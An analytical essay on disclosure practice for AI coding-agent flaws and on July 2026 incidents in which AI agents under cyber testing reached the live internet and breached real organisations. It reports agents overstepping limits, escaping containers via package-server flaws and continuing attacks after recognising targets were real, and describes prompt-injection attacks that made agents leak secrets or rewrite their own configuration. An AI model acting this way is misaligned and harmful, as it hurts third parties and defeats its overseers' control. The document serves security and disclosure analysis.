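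Guan told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ on CVE identifiers, "but the advisory is a must." He also argued that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because people without a sandbox know they are unprotected. This goes too far as a general rule, because even with the second flaw, the sandbox still limited which files a command could change and blocked ordinary connections to unapproved hosts. The argument is stronger for people who gave the agent more freedom because they trusted the sandbox. Anthropic had encouraged this by presenting the sandbox as a safe way to run commands without permission prompts.

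Guan recommends that anyone who used a wildcard on a machine that held credentials assume data may have been stolen at any time in the exposure window. Replacing every key would be sensible for a build server that processed text from strangers, but excessive for a developer who worked only on trusted code, since neither Lyons nor SecurityWeek reports a real attack. Users have to make this judgment themselves because they hold the network logs for an installed agent. They first heard of the flaw from Guan on 20 May, 50 days after the date Anthropic gives for the fix, and some of the autumn logs may have been gone by then.

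### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three run unattended on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated tasks, where they have access to secret keys and read text that outsiders can post. A prompt injection in that text could make them disclose the keys, in some cases in a public comment.

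All three companies paid for the reports, and none issued a CVE or an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After confirming that it could, the company raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

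OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets when a proposed change comes from a fork, the separate copy of a repository from which outsiders usually contribute. This protects many projects that use Anthropic's tool from the attack. But project owners can change the default, and the attacks on Google's and GitHub's agents began with issues, the threads where people report bugs. An advisory could have explained which settings left a project exposed, so that its owner could check them in a few minutes.

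The Next Web attributes the companies' silence partly to the nature of prompt injection. No release makes a model reliably ignore instructions from strangers, so a vendor may have no fix to announce. This makes an advisory harder to write, but the CVE Program recommends assigning identifiers even to flaws without a fix. Vendors can also recommend a workaround that doesn't depend on the model, such as removing the agent's access to valuable keys.

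Anthropic did add to the "security considerations" in its documentation, which helps people setting up the tool for the first time. But a team that installed it months earlier has little reason to read the documentation again.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates are the best argument for not publishing an advisory. If nearly everyone receives the fix within days, most readers of an advisory don't need to do anything. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 2.1.335 on 3 December 2026, so installations that update automatically stopped running the vulnerable versions long ago.

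Anthropic offers several ways to stay on an older release of Claude Code. Users can choose the stable channel instead of the latest one, or turn off automatic updates. According to the tracking site claudekit, since version 2.1.163 administrators can also set a minimum and maximum version, and Claude Code won't start outside that range. To choose a safe minimum, administrators need to know which releases contain security fixes.

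An update also cannot undo a theft that has already happened. Without an advisory, a company that had left its list of hosts empty for 37 days would have had no reason to check its network logs for signs of one, however quickly it updated.

In other cases, Anthropic has published an advisory even though automatic updates had already delivered the fix. It did so for CVE-2026-25725, under the name of Claude Code, according to GitLab.

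### The risk of alerting attackers

Vendors also worry that an advisory will help attackers, who can learn from it that a flaw exists and roughly where to look while some users still run the old version. The concern is legitimate, especially for installed programs whose code is not public.

Attackers could already learn more about the second Claude Code flaw from public code than from an advisory. The corrected code was public for four days before Anthropic shipped it, while every user with a wildcard was still vulnerable. Version 2.1.88 then exposed more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, and people copied the repository over 40,000 times. Anyone determined to find the flaw could have compared the old and new code. The lack of an advisory mainly affected users, who had no reason to read the code.

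The same concern can justify a delay. Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-25725 in version 2.1.2 on 9 January 2026 without mentioning the flaw in the release notes. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) dates the CVE record to 6 February, so automatic updates had 28 days to spread before users learned which versions were affected and why they should update. Anthropic could have handled the second network flaw in the same way.

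For hosted agents, the argument for withholding an advisory mostly no longer applies once the vendor has updated every server, because no vulnerable copies remain to attack. Customers may still need to replace keys.

Another objection is that users would receive too many notices. Anthropic's changelog lists 23 releases of Claude Code between 25 March and 18 April 2026, and many of them tighten permission checks. If each such change had its own advisory, users would soon ignore advisories, as they do permission prompts. A vendor could reserve advisories for flaws that break a documented protection or require users to act, and mark smaller improvements as security changes in the release notes. Both network flaws would qualify, since each bypassed a limit that users had deliberately set.

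### Changes in practice since then

None of the three companies is known to have published an advisory for Comment and Control, and Anthropic is not known to have published one for the second network flaw. Anthropic has nevertheless become somewhat more open about security changes. On 17 April 2026, it labelled three entries "Security" in the notes for version 2.1.113. But it listed another security fix in that release, for an error that let commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt, among the ordinary bug fixes.

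In late May, Anthropic also published the overview of its sandboxes that Willison praised. It describes some risks the company had missed, including a way to smuggle data out through Anthropic's own file service (Willison, 2026). The overview is useful to engineers who design sandboxes, but a scanner cannot check an installed version against it.

The clearest improvement is in advisories and documentation for later flaws. The advisory for CVE-2026-55607 names Claude Code and the part that failed, and the sandbox documentation now lists some weaknesses by version. With a similar note about wildcards, the operator of a server pinned to 2.1.89 would know whether to upgrade and which keys to replace.

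## Choosing when to publish and how much detail to give

A vendor that decides to publish has to choose when to do so and how much to reveal at that point. These are separate choices, though arguments about disclosure often treat them as one, as if the only options were complete details now or silence until later. For example, a vendor can name the affected versions on the day of the fix and hold back a working demonstration for a month. A researcher whose report has gone unanswered can also warn users without publishing a working exploit.

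### From a bare notice to a working attack

Each level of detail below includes everything in the rows above it. "Defenders" are security teams that look after other people's machines, and "evaluators" are people who test agents for buyers, governments or research.

| Level of detail | Users | Defenders | Evaluators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice: product, affected versions and fixed version | Know whether to update | Can find vulnerable machines | Can count the flaw but not judge it | Learn which two releases to compare |
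| Class of flaw: the boundary that failed and the type of error | Know which protection not to rely on | Can choose a workaround and look for past attacks | Can look for the same error in other products | Learn which part of the code to study |
| Harmless self-test: a check that reveals the flaw without doing damage | Can confirm that an update worked | Can check machines with different settings | Can verify the vendor's account | Get most of a simple attack, but less of a complex one |
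| Full proof of concept: a working attack and everything needed to repeat it | Gain little | Can build and test detection rules | Can measure how often the attack succeeds | Get an attack they can adapt |

AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin about Amazon's coding agent Kiro, gives little detail. It names the affected versions, the tool that wrote files without enough restriction, and one example of a file that an attacker could have changed. That is enough for a developer who only needs to update, but a security team looking for past attacks would want a full list of the files to inspect.

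*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026), a post by a researcher at the security company Intezer, is at the other end of the range. It describes how text hidden in a web page could make Kiro rewrite, without approval, the file that lists which outside programs it starts. The post includes the planted text and the resulting file, and explains what the attacker's server does. A fix had been available for more than three months when the post was published, so the risk to Kiro users was modest, but the same wording might work on another agent with a similar weakness.

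A brief description of a flaw gives away more of the attack for coding agents than for much other software. Turning a short description of a memory error in a web browser into a working attack has traditionally taken a specialist days or weeks. An attack on an agent may need only a few sentences of plain English, and Fishbein notes that her planted instructions looked to the model like a reasonable setup task. Anyone who knows that an agent can edit its own startup file can guess most of the remaining steps in the attack.

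Withholding the exact text of an injection is still sometimes worthwhile, because that text is the part most likely to work against other systems. Researchers can publish the class of flaw, the conditions under which the attack works and its success rate, and send the text privately to vendors and evaluators who need to repeat the test.

### What makes a report reproducible

A conventional flaw usually behaves the same way every time, so a report needs little more than the version, the operating system and the settings. A report on an agent also has to name the model and give the number of attempts, because a model may follow a planted instruction once and not follow it the next time. Fishbein's post is more thorough than most but is still incomplete.

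| What to record | Why another tester needs it | What Fishbein gives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | The flaw may exist only in some releases | Kiro 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, with exact build identifiers |
| Model version | Another model may refuse the same text | "Auto" in tests of both versions, and Qwen 3 Coder in a separate test |
| Settings | Approval and sandbox settings can block the attack | Default settings |
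| Operating system | File locations and sandboxes differ | macOS and Ubuntu, with the processor type |
| Number of attempts | A single success reveals little about how reliable the attack is | No total |
| Number of successes | Together with the attempts, it gives a success rate | No total, only that the attack worked "within one or two attempts" |

The "Auto" setting lets Kiro choose the model, so another tester cannot be sure of using the same one. Even a named model can change on the vendor's servers while the agent on the laptop stays at the same version. Recording the date of each test helps with both problems. The macOS entry also pairs version 15.5 with a kernel number from a later release, so one of the two is probably wrong. The error is small, but it could lead someone trying to rebuild the test to use the wrong system.

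"Within one or two attempts" could describe two successes in two attempts or a much longer series with some failures, so the phrase doesn't establish how reliable the attack was. The total numbers of attempts and successes would show how much evidence there was and give the vendor a baseline for judging whether a later fix helped.

The researchers were careful to serve the planted page from their own machine instead of trying to place it in live search results, where another Kiro user might have found it. They also limited the demonstration to sending basic system information, and only to that machine. A vendor could turn this design into a self-test by replacing the planted program with one that displays a warning and stops.

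### The 90-day deadline

Researchers commonly give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The best-known version of this policy comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its 2021 policy, Project Zero publishes technical details 90 days after its report if the vendor has not fixed the flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, so that users have time to install it. A vendor that is nearly finished can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

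In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial that further separates the timing of disclosure from the amount of detail. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical information. Users learn that a fix should be coming, and the public can see if a vendor has gone three months without releasing one.

CERT/CC's long-standing policy is to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, except in special circumstances. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, has traditionally given vendors 120 days before publishing.

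Researchers use these deadlines to announce what they will do. The deadlines do not oblige vendors to act, and they work only if vendors believe the announcement. In three cases from 2026, the intervals were far from the standard pattern.

| Product | From report to fix | From report to the researcher's publication | State of the fix at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor for Windows | More than 211 days | 211 days | No fix |
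| Kiro | 51 days | 159 days | Fixed 108 days earlier |
| VS Code | Not known exactly | About one hour | No fix |

### Cursor's 211 days

When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for Git inside the project and ran any file it found there named git.exe. A malicious repository could therefore run an attacker's program as soon as someone opened it. Security specialists call this an untrusted search path. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the attack involved neither an agent nor a model, so limits on what the agent could do would not have stopped it.

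Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives the history of the report. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI products, wrote to Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025 and got no reply. On 15 January, after Mindgard asked for a contact on LinkedIn, Cursor's head of security explained that an automated invitation to the company's bug bounty programme had failed. Mindgard then resubmitted the report through HackerOne, which runs the programme. HackerOne's staff closed it the next day as out of scope, reopened it after reproducing the flaw, and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but got no substantive answer.

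A 90-day deadline would have expired on 15 March, but Mindgard waited another 121 days and published on 14 July. In its post, Mindgard explained the flaw in full and included a harmless demonstration that used the Windows Calculator in place of an attacker's program. As workarounds, it suggested that companies use Windows policies to stop programs running from project folders, and that individuals open untrusted repositories in a disposable virtual machine.

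After seven months, full publication was a reasonable choice for Mindgard, though it increased the risk to users who never saw the post and continued to open projects as before. Mindgard could hardly have named the class of flaw in an earlier warning without giving away the attack, because the two are almost the same here. A vague warning to be careful with repositories on Windows would have protected few people and put little pressure on Cursor.

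Cursor argued in its reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, that customers are responsible for deciding which repositories they open. It noted that the attack worked only on Windows and only with a file of that exact name, and it recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that restricts what an unfamiliar project can do. Cursor also admitted that it had failed to respond to Mindgard promptly. Workspace Trust was a usable workaround, but only for users who had enabled it, and they had no particular reason to do so before the flaw became public.

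Amazon judged the same type of error differently. On 4 August, three weeks after Mindgard's post, AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) announced that Kiro on Windows could run a program planted in a project folder, for which AWS assigned two CVEs. It had also assigned one in June for a flaw in the software behind its Amazon Q coding assistant, even though AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) acknowledges that the attack required the user to trust the workspace. AWS does not link the Kiro finding to Mindgard's post, so the timing may be a coincidence. The Kiro case still shows why publishing the class of flaw is useful, since a mistake in one editor is worth looking for in others.

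Cursor changed its mind in practice. In an August 2026 update to its reply, it said that the product no longer looks for Git in the open folder and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The update came within seven weeks of publication, after seven months in which Mindgard saw no progress. Cursor has not explained what prompted the fix, but publicity is the most likely reason. Before the update, a user had posted a *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* about the fix. In response, Cursor pointed to the updated post, called the criticism of its communication "fair feedback" and promised to work on it.

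Mindgard's account also has weaknesses. It gives the number of new Cursor versions since the report as 197 in one place and more than 70 in another. Its last documented test was on version 3.2.16 on 30 April, 75 days before publication. Cursor's reply did not dispute that the flaw was still present, but the old test affected the public record. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), published on 17 July, explicitly names only that version. It marks other versions as affected by default and was last updated before Cursor announced the fix. Depending on which field a scanner reads, it may flag only 3.2.16 or every version, including repaired ones.

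### The Kiro fix and its missing notice

Fishbein and Kodem Security's Eran Segal reported the Kiro flaw through HackerOne on 11 February 2026, and the report reached Amazon's disclosure team on 6 March. On 3 April, Amazon told them that the latest release contained a fix, but did not give its version number. The researchers tested version 0.11.130 and found that the attack no longer worked. Amazon had fixed the flaw in 51 days, well inside the usual deadline.

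Sources disagree about when Amazon told the public. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026), a post by a company that offers code review, states that the CVE and the advisory appeared on 22 July, which would be 110 days after the fix. Amazon's bulletin is dated 2 June, 60 days after the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists 2 June as the publication date and 22 July as the date the entry was last changed, which may be where the wrong date came from.

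Even the 60-day figure is correct only if the bulletin covers the flaw Fishbein reported. Hyrax treats the bulletin's flaw and hers as the same, but AWS credits another company, Cymulate, and does not mention Intezer or Kodem. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for her report. The bulletin's description is broad enough to include her attack, because both involve Kiro's file-writing tool and versions before 0.11, but it gives a different file as its example.

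If the bulletin covers both attacks, Amazon told users about them two months late and should have credited both teams. If it does not, Amazon never issued an official notice for Fishbein's flaw, and users first heard of it from her on 20 July, 108 days after the fix. Amazon could clarify which attacks the bulletin covers by adding a sentence to it.

The delay did not make the record more accurate either. An early copy of the CVE record, preserved in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists all versions below 11 as affected instead of all versions below 0.11. A scanner that relied on this copy would have flagged fixed versions as vulnerable, including the later 1.0 releases. The 20 October version of the record has the correct number.

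Keeping quiet also did little to hide the weakness. *AWS Kiro*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how attackers could run commands on the day Kiro was released because the agent could edit its own settings files. Amazon received the report on 15 July 2025 and had fixed the flaw by 5 August, again without issuing a CVE. In October, AWS responded to the blog's posts with *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin on prompt injection in both products. Six months after the first fix, Fishbein and Segal found that a similar settings file in the user's home folder had no protection. Cymulate reported another case of the same weakness. When several teams find closely related flaws in one product within a year, attackers can probably find them too.

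### One hour's notice for VS Code

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, is built on the open-source Code OSS, as are several editors with built-in agents, including Kiro. Askar's *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug* showed that clicking a link could expose a user's GitHub token, which gives access to their repositories, including private ones. The link opened a browser version of VS Code, which failed to separate the contents of a malicious notebook from the user's keyboard input.

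*Researcher Drops a New VS Code Zero-Day After Losing Trust* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the researcher, Askar, told a contact at GitHub about a VS Code flaw and published a working exploit an hour later. He did not report the flaw to Microsoft's security team. SecurityWeek's *VS Code Vulnerability Allows One-Click GitHub Token Theft* says he made this choice because Microsoft had silently fixed an earlier flaw that he reported and had not credited him. He called that process a "horrible experience".

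An hour is too short for almost any company to write and test a fix. OODA Loop's *VS Code Vulnerability Allows One-Click GitHub Token Theft* reports that Microsoft patched the browser version of VS Code on 3 June, which immediately protected all its users. The desktop version was harder to attack but still had no patch then, and its users would have to install one when it was released.

Askar's complaint about credit may well be justified, but it does not justify putting users at risk. He could have published a warning and the class of flaw, given Microsoft a short deadline, and released the exploit afterwards. CERT/CC also accepts reports from researchers who no longer want to deal with a vendor. Still, vendors may overlook that silent fixes can discourage the private reports they depend on, because a researcher who feels badly treated has less reason to report privately the next time.

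### How quickly AI systems turn a patch into an attack

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched code with the old version, but turning it into an exploit has traditionally taken time, during which more users update. Language models are making the work faster and cheaper.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a public description helps an AI agent exploit a flaw. An agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had the CVE description, and 7% without it. The sample was small and the model is now very old, but the comparison isolates the effect of the description.

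In a later, larger study, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues had cooperating agents rebuild vulnerable programs and attack them. The agents produced working exploits for 428 of 841 recent CVEs, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. In August 2025, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported a system that wrote exploits for newly published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each.

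In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test in which its Claude Mythos Preview model received a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model selected 40 that seemed exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Exploiting flaws of this kind used to require rare expertise.

These results do not measure how quickly real attackers work. The 2025 agents failed on almost half of the CVEs, the Linux test excluded flaws that the model rated unpromising, and Anthropic was testing its own product. A laboratory exploit also has to reach a victim to do harm. The records for Kiro show no sign of a wave of attacks. The US agency CISA knew of no exploitation on the day the CVE appeared. A statistical forecast from late October, reproduced by GCVE, put the chance of exploitation activity at about 0.8%. Such forecasts usually cover the next 30 days.

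None of these experiments focused on coding agents, but flaws in coding agents should be easier to exploit than flaws in the Linux kernel. Many are simple logic errors, such as a file missing from a list of protected files. Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, so anyone can read each change as the vendor makes it. A capable attacker can probably have a working exploit within hours of learning which release contains the fix.

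If attackers can find a flaw by comparing releases, there is less reason to stay silent for long after a fix. Two months passed between the Kiro fix and Amazon's bulletin. An attacker who compared releases would have needed only a small part of that time to find the flaw, while a team with a pinned version had no reason to upgrade. Withholding a full demonstration is also less useful against such attackers, though it still stops people who would use a finished attack but can't build one.

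Faster exploitation also makes it more important that users get the update before the description appears. The Fang experiment suggests that even a short description helps an attacker considerably, and a notice identifies one release among the dozens a vendor may publish in a few months. AWS announced the planted-program flaw in Kiro's 1.0 releases on 4 August 2026, but Kiro's release notes show that automatic updates for its editor were only "enabled again" on 18 August. Until then, users had to download the latest 1.0 release themselves, so for two weeks attackers could read the announcement while many users probably still had the vulnerable version.

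### A staged schedule

The schedule below puts updates first, warnings soon afterwards and working attacks last. The 30-day interval comes from Project Zero's policy. The other periods after a fix are judgments about how long updates take to spread, and a vendor with good data on its own users could improve on them.

| State of the flaw | Notice to users | Class of flaw and self-test | Working demonstration |
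|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in an installed agent | When automatic updates have reached most users, and no later than 7 days after release | With the notice | 30 days after the fix |
| Fixed in a hosted agent | When the last server has the fix | With the notice | 7 days later, so that customers can replace keys first |
| Unfixed after 90 days | On day 90, with a workaround | As much as users need to apply the workaround | 30 days after a fix, or earlier if the vendor denies that the flaw exists |
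| Exploited by attackers | Within 72 hours of confirming an attack, whether or not a fix exists | What defenders need to block the attack and find its traces | 30 days after the fix |

For Kiro, this would have meant a notice by 10 April and a full demonstration from 3 May. Cursor's Windows users would have heard about the flaw on 15 March, four months earlier than they did. The notice would also have revealed most of the attack, because users could not have been told a useful workaround without it. This is uncomfortable, but waiting until July left them exposed to the same flaw without warning.

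The row on exploited flaws is the strictest because attackers already know what secrecy is supposed to keep from them. Users can disconnect the agent, change a setting or replace their keys even if the vendor has no fix. The EU's reporting rules set no deadline in hours for telling users, so a vendor that wants to act quickly has to set its own.

If the vendor disputes the flaw, researchers may have to publish a working demonstration earlier than planned, because users and buyers cannot tell whose account is right unless someone independent can repeat the test. Sending the demonstration to CERT/CC or another coordinator first may resolve the dispute without publishing it.

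The schedule also has to allow for several people finding the same flaw. A vendor that receives two reports of a flaw should tell each researcher that someone else has reported it and agree on one publication date with both, since whoever publishes first reveals the flaw to everyone. If either researcher publishes early, the vendor should release its notice that day, even if most users don't have the update yet.

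## Reporting an escape made by the model itself

In most cases so far, a researcher found the flaw and reported it to a vendor. In July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents in their own security tests had acted against real targets on the internet without an outside attacker steering them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Claude models breached three organisations during tests for Anthropic. Agents tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations, without success.

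People who use or regulate the model need an incident report that covers what it did, whom it harmed and whether it would behave the same way in a product. If the model escaped through a flaw in software that others also run, those users need an ordinary security advisory that lists the affected and fixed versions. An administrator of a package server may have no interest in AI and will rely on a scanner, which cannot process a developer's account of its model's behaviour. The incident reports that some AI laws require do not help this administrator either, because they go to authorities.

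The two documents also have different authors and schedules. The software's maintainer should publish the advisory once users can install a fix, but the model's developer may need weeks to work out why the model acted as it did. Combining them would either delay the warning or rush the investigation. The two should still refer to each other, so that the advisory's readers learn that an agent has already exploited the flaw, and the incident report's readers can look up each flaw by its CVE.

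### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the breach in a technical report of August 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build a working attack on a given software flaw. The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. From 8 July, agents used flaws in this server to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and copy four private code repositories.

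An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later and announced the link on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable functions, reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests the next day. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

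### The advisories for Artifactory

An incident report cannot replace an ordinary advisory like JFrog's. JFrog, which is a CNA, published entries for 13 Artifactory flaws on 27 July, 21 days after OpenAI's first report, and for a second batch on 12 August. The entries list the affected versions in each release line. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) explains that the company's cloud customers already had the fixes, but customers with their own servers had to upgrade.

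These entries are hard to match to the incident, however. OpenAI's report identifies only one Artifactory flaw by number, CVE-2026-66384, which allowed agents to put altered content in the server's store of trusted software. OpenAI states that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. The report gives no CVE numbers for the flaws that let the agents reach the internet. CVE-2026-65616, a failure to check the signature on a login token, fits the description of the flaw OpenAI reported on 6 July. But four of the flaws published on 27 July could make the server contact addresses it shouldn't, and readers can't tell which of them, if any, the agents used. An administrator can install all the fixes but can't know which traces to look for in old logs.

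The public record of CVE-2026-66384 has the opposite gap, because it does not mention that agents had exploited the flaw. The record, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), gives a moderate score of 5.3 and credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI as the finder. A security team would reasonably take the flaw for a routine discovery and give the update low priority. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) reports that CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by 28 August. OpenAI's technical report, published two days earlier, was probably the reason.

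The Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) made the connection much sooner. By 31 July, its advisory on the patched flaws, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), listed OpenAI's incident page among its references.

The fixes also came in stages. According to the software blog ToolsLib (2026), version 7.161.15 fixed several flaws that together could lead to a critical attack, eight of them credited to OpenAI. CVE-2026-66384 was not fixed until 7.161.16. A customer who upgraded promptly in July may therefore have had to upgrade again in August.

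JFrog presents the episode as a success for fast repair. It claims that OpenAI had a "fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but does not date that event. The claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents exploited further unknown flaws in Artifactory after the 6 July rebuild.

### The tests by Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude gained access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

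In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one that belonged to a security company. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. There was nothing for an advisory to cover because no flaw in a widely used product was involved.

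The three affected organisations needed to hear from Anthropic directly. It notified them on 27 July, except for one that it had not managed to reach by the time it published. The other two had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

AISI (2026) detected unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (2026), says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what was prohibited there. This was not strictly a sandbox escape, because the sandbox was never meant to block the connection.

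### What each organisation published

| Information | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and settings | Isolated containers with a shared package server and no direct internet access | A partner's test environment, online by mistake | Two cyber challenges with deliberate internet access |
| Flawed component | Artifactory and the Linux kernel | No flawed product, only a misconfiguration | No flaw needed to reach the internet |
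| Version | Not given for either | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Maintainer told | JFrog, from 6 July | Irregular, on 27 July | Not applicable |
| Patch status | Artifactory patched by JFrog and removed from the test environment by OpenAI | No patch needed, all cyber tests stopped on 23 July | No patch needed, tests stopped |
| Safeguards switched off | Cyber classifiers, production system prompts and Auto-review | Classifiers and monitoring, but not safety training | Some of the developers' cyber safeguards |
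| Number of runs | No total | 141,006 reviewed, 6 affected | 122, of which 10 affected |
| Logs shared | About 1,300 transcripts, with investigators only | One redacted transcript promised to the public | A 35-page technical report with details of the activity |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour, CrowdStrike on key findings | Under discussion with METR | AISI investigated its own tests |

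The two rates of misbehavior are not comparable. AISI's agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs, counting only runs of the challenges in question. Anthropic's misbehaved in about one in 23,500, counting every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A fair comparison would need the number of times Anthropic ran the three affected scenarios, which Anthropic does not give.

A count of incidents for each model can mislead in the same way. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These counts are little evidence of which model is safer unless the reader also knows how many runs each model had and which safeguards were off.

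### One headline, several causes

These cases had different causes and offer different lessons, although a newspaper could reasonably describe any of them as AI agents going rogue and attacking real organisations.

| Cause | Example | What it suggests about the model | What it suggests about the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new flaw | OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory | It can find weaknesses that defenders do not know about | It relied too heavily on one shared service |
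| A known flaw without a patch in place | On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit for the Linux kernel | It can adapt other people's work, which takes less skill | It may have been slow to update |
| A misconfiguration | Irregular's test machines were online | Little about its ability to escape, more about whether it stops when a target proves real | It did not check that the boundary existed |
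| Permitted access | AISI's agents had the internet but no explicit limits | It may not infer limits that nobody states | It gave incomplete instructions |

OpenAI's incident involved more than one of these causes, and it is difficult to judge how much each contributed without the missing details, most importantly the Artifactory version. CVE-2026-65618, one of the flaws JFrog published on 27 July, affects only versions before 7.133.6, while most of the others also affected much newer releases, including early versions of the 7.161 line. If the agents used CVE-2026-65618, OpenAI was running an old release, and updating would have removed the flaw even though nobody outside JFrog knew about it. OpenAI could not have patched the flaw in advance if it was still present in the newest release.

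It is also unclear whether OpenAI had enabled anonymous access on the server. ToolsLib quotes JFrog's warning that the critical attack requires this setting, which is off by default. OpenAI's timeline mentions anonymous access tokens and storage that anyone could read, so OpenAI may have turned it on. But JFrog also fixed a flaw that could cause the server to issue such tokens when the setting was off. OpenAI could have answered the question by stating how it had configured the server.

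OpenAI calls the kernel flaw "recent" but gives no date for the patch. The date matters because an operator that is two months behind on patches deserves more blame than one that is two days behind. The same applies to the SharedRoot attack on Claude Cowork, which also depended on a known kernel flaw.

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. This is persuasive for the early part of each run, because Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated. It is less persuasive for the later part of the four Opus 4.7 runs, because each time the model recognised that the company was real and did not stop. The internal research model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but rightly cautions that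 three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Users of coding agents will want to know whether the product on their laptop could do the same. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, running the models with Codex's normal harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its original level. It also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the original rate, so users can't work out how often to expect such behaviour. Neither of the models in AISI's incident is sold in the configuration AISI tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

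### Why the developers withheld details

Anthropic said it could not yet release most of its transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. This is a good reason while those organisations are still repairing their systems, particularly as one of them may not have known about the breach. It becomes weaker once the repairs are complete, and it never applied to figures such as the number of runs per scenario.

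OpenAI said it withheld details mainly to protect its intellectual property. It limited the outside investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some quantitative details, such as the length of the transcripts. A competitor might learn something about OpenAI's training from the reasoning or those details. OpenAI also left out the version number of a package server it no longer uses in that environment. The version number would reveal much less, and OpenAI does not explain why it was omitted.

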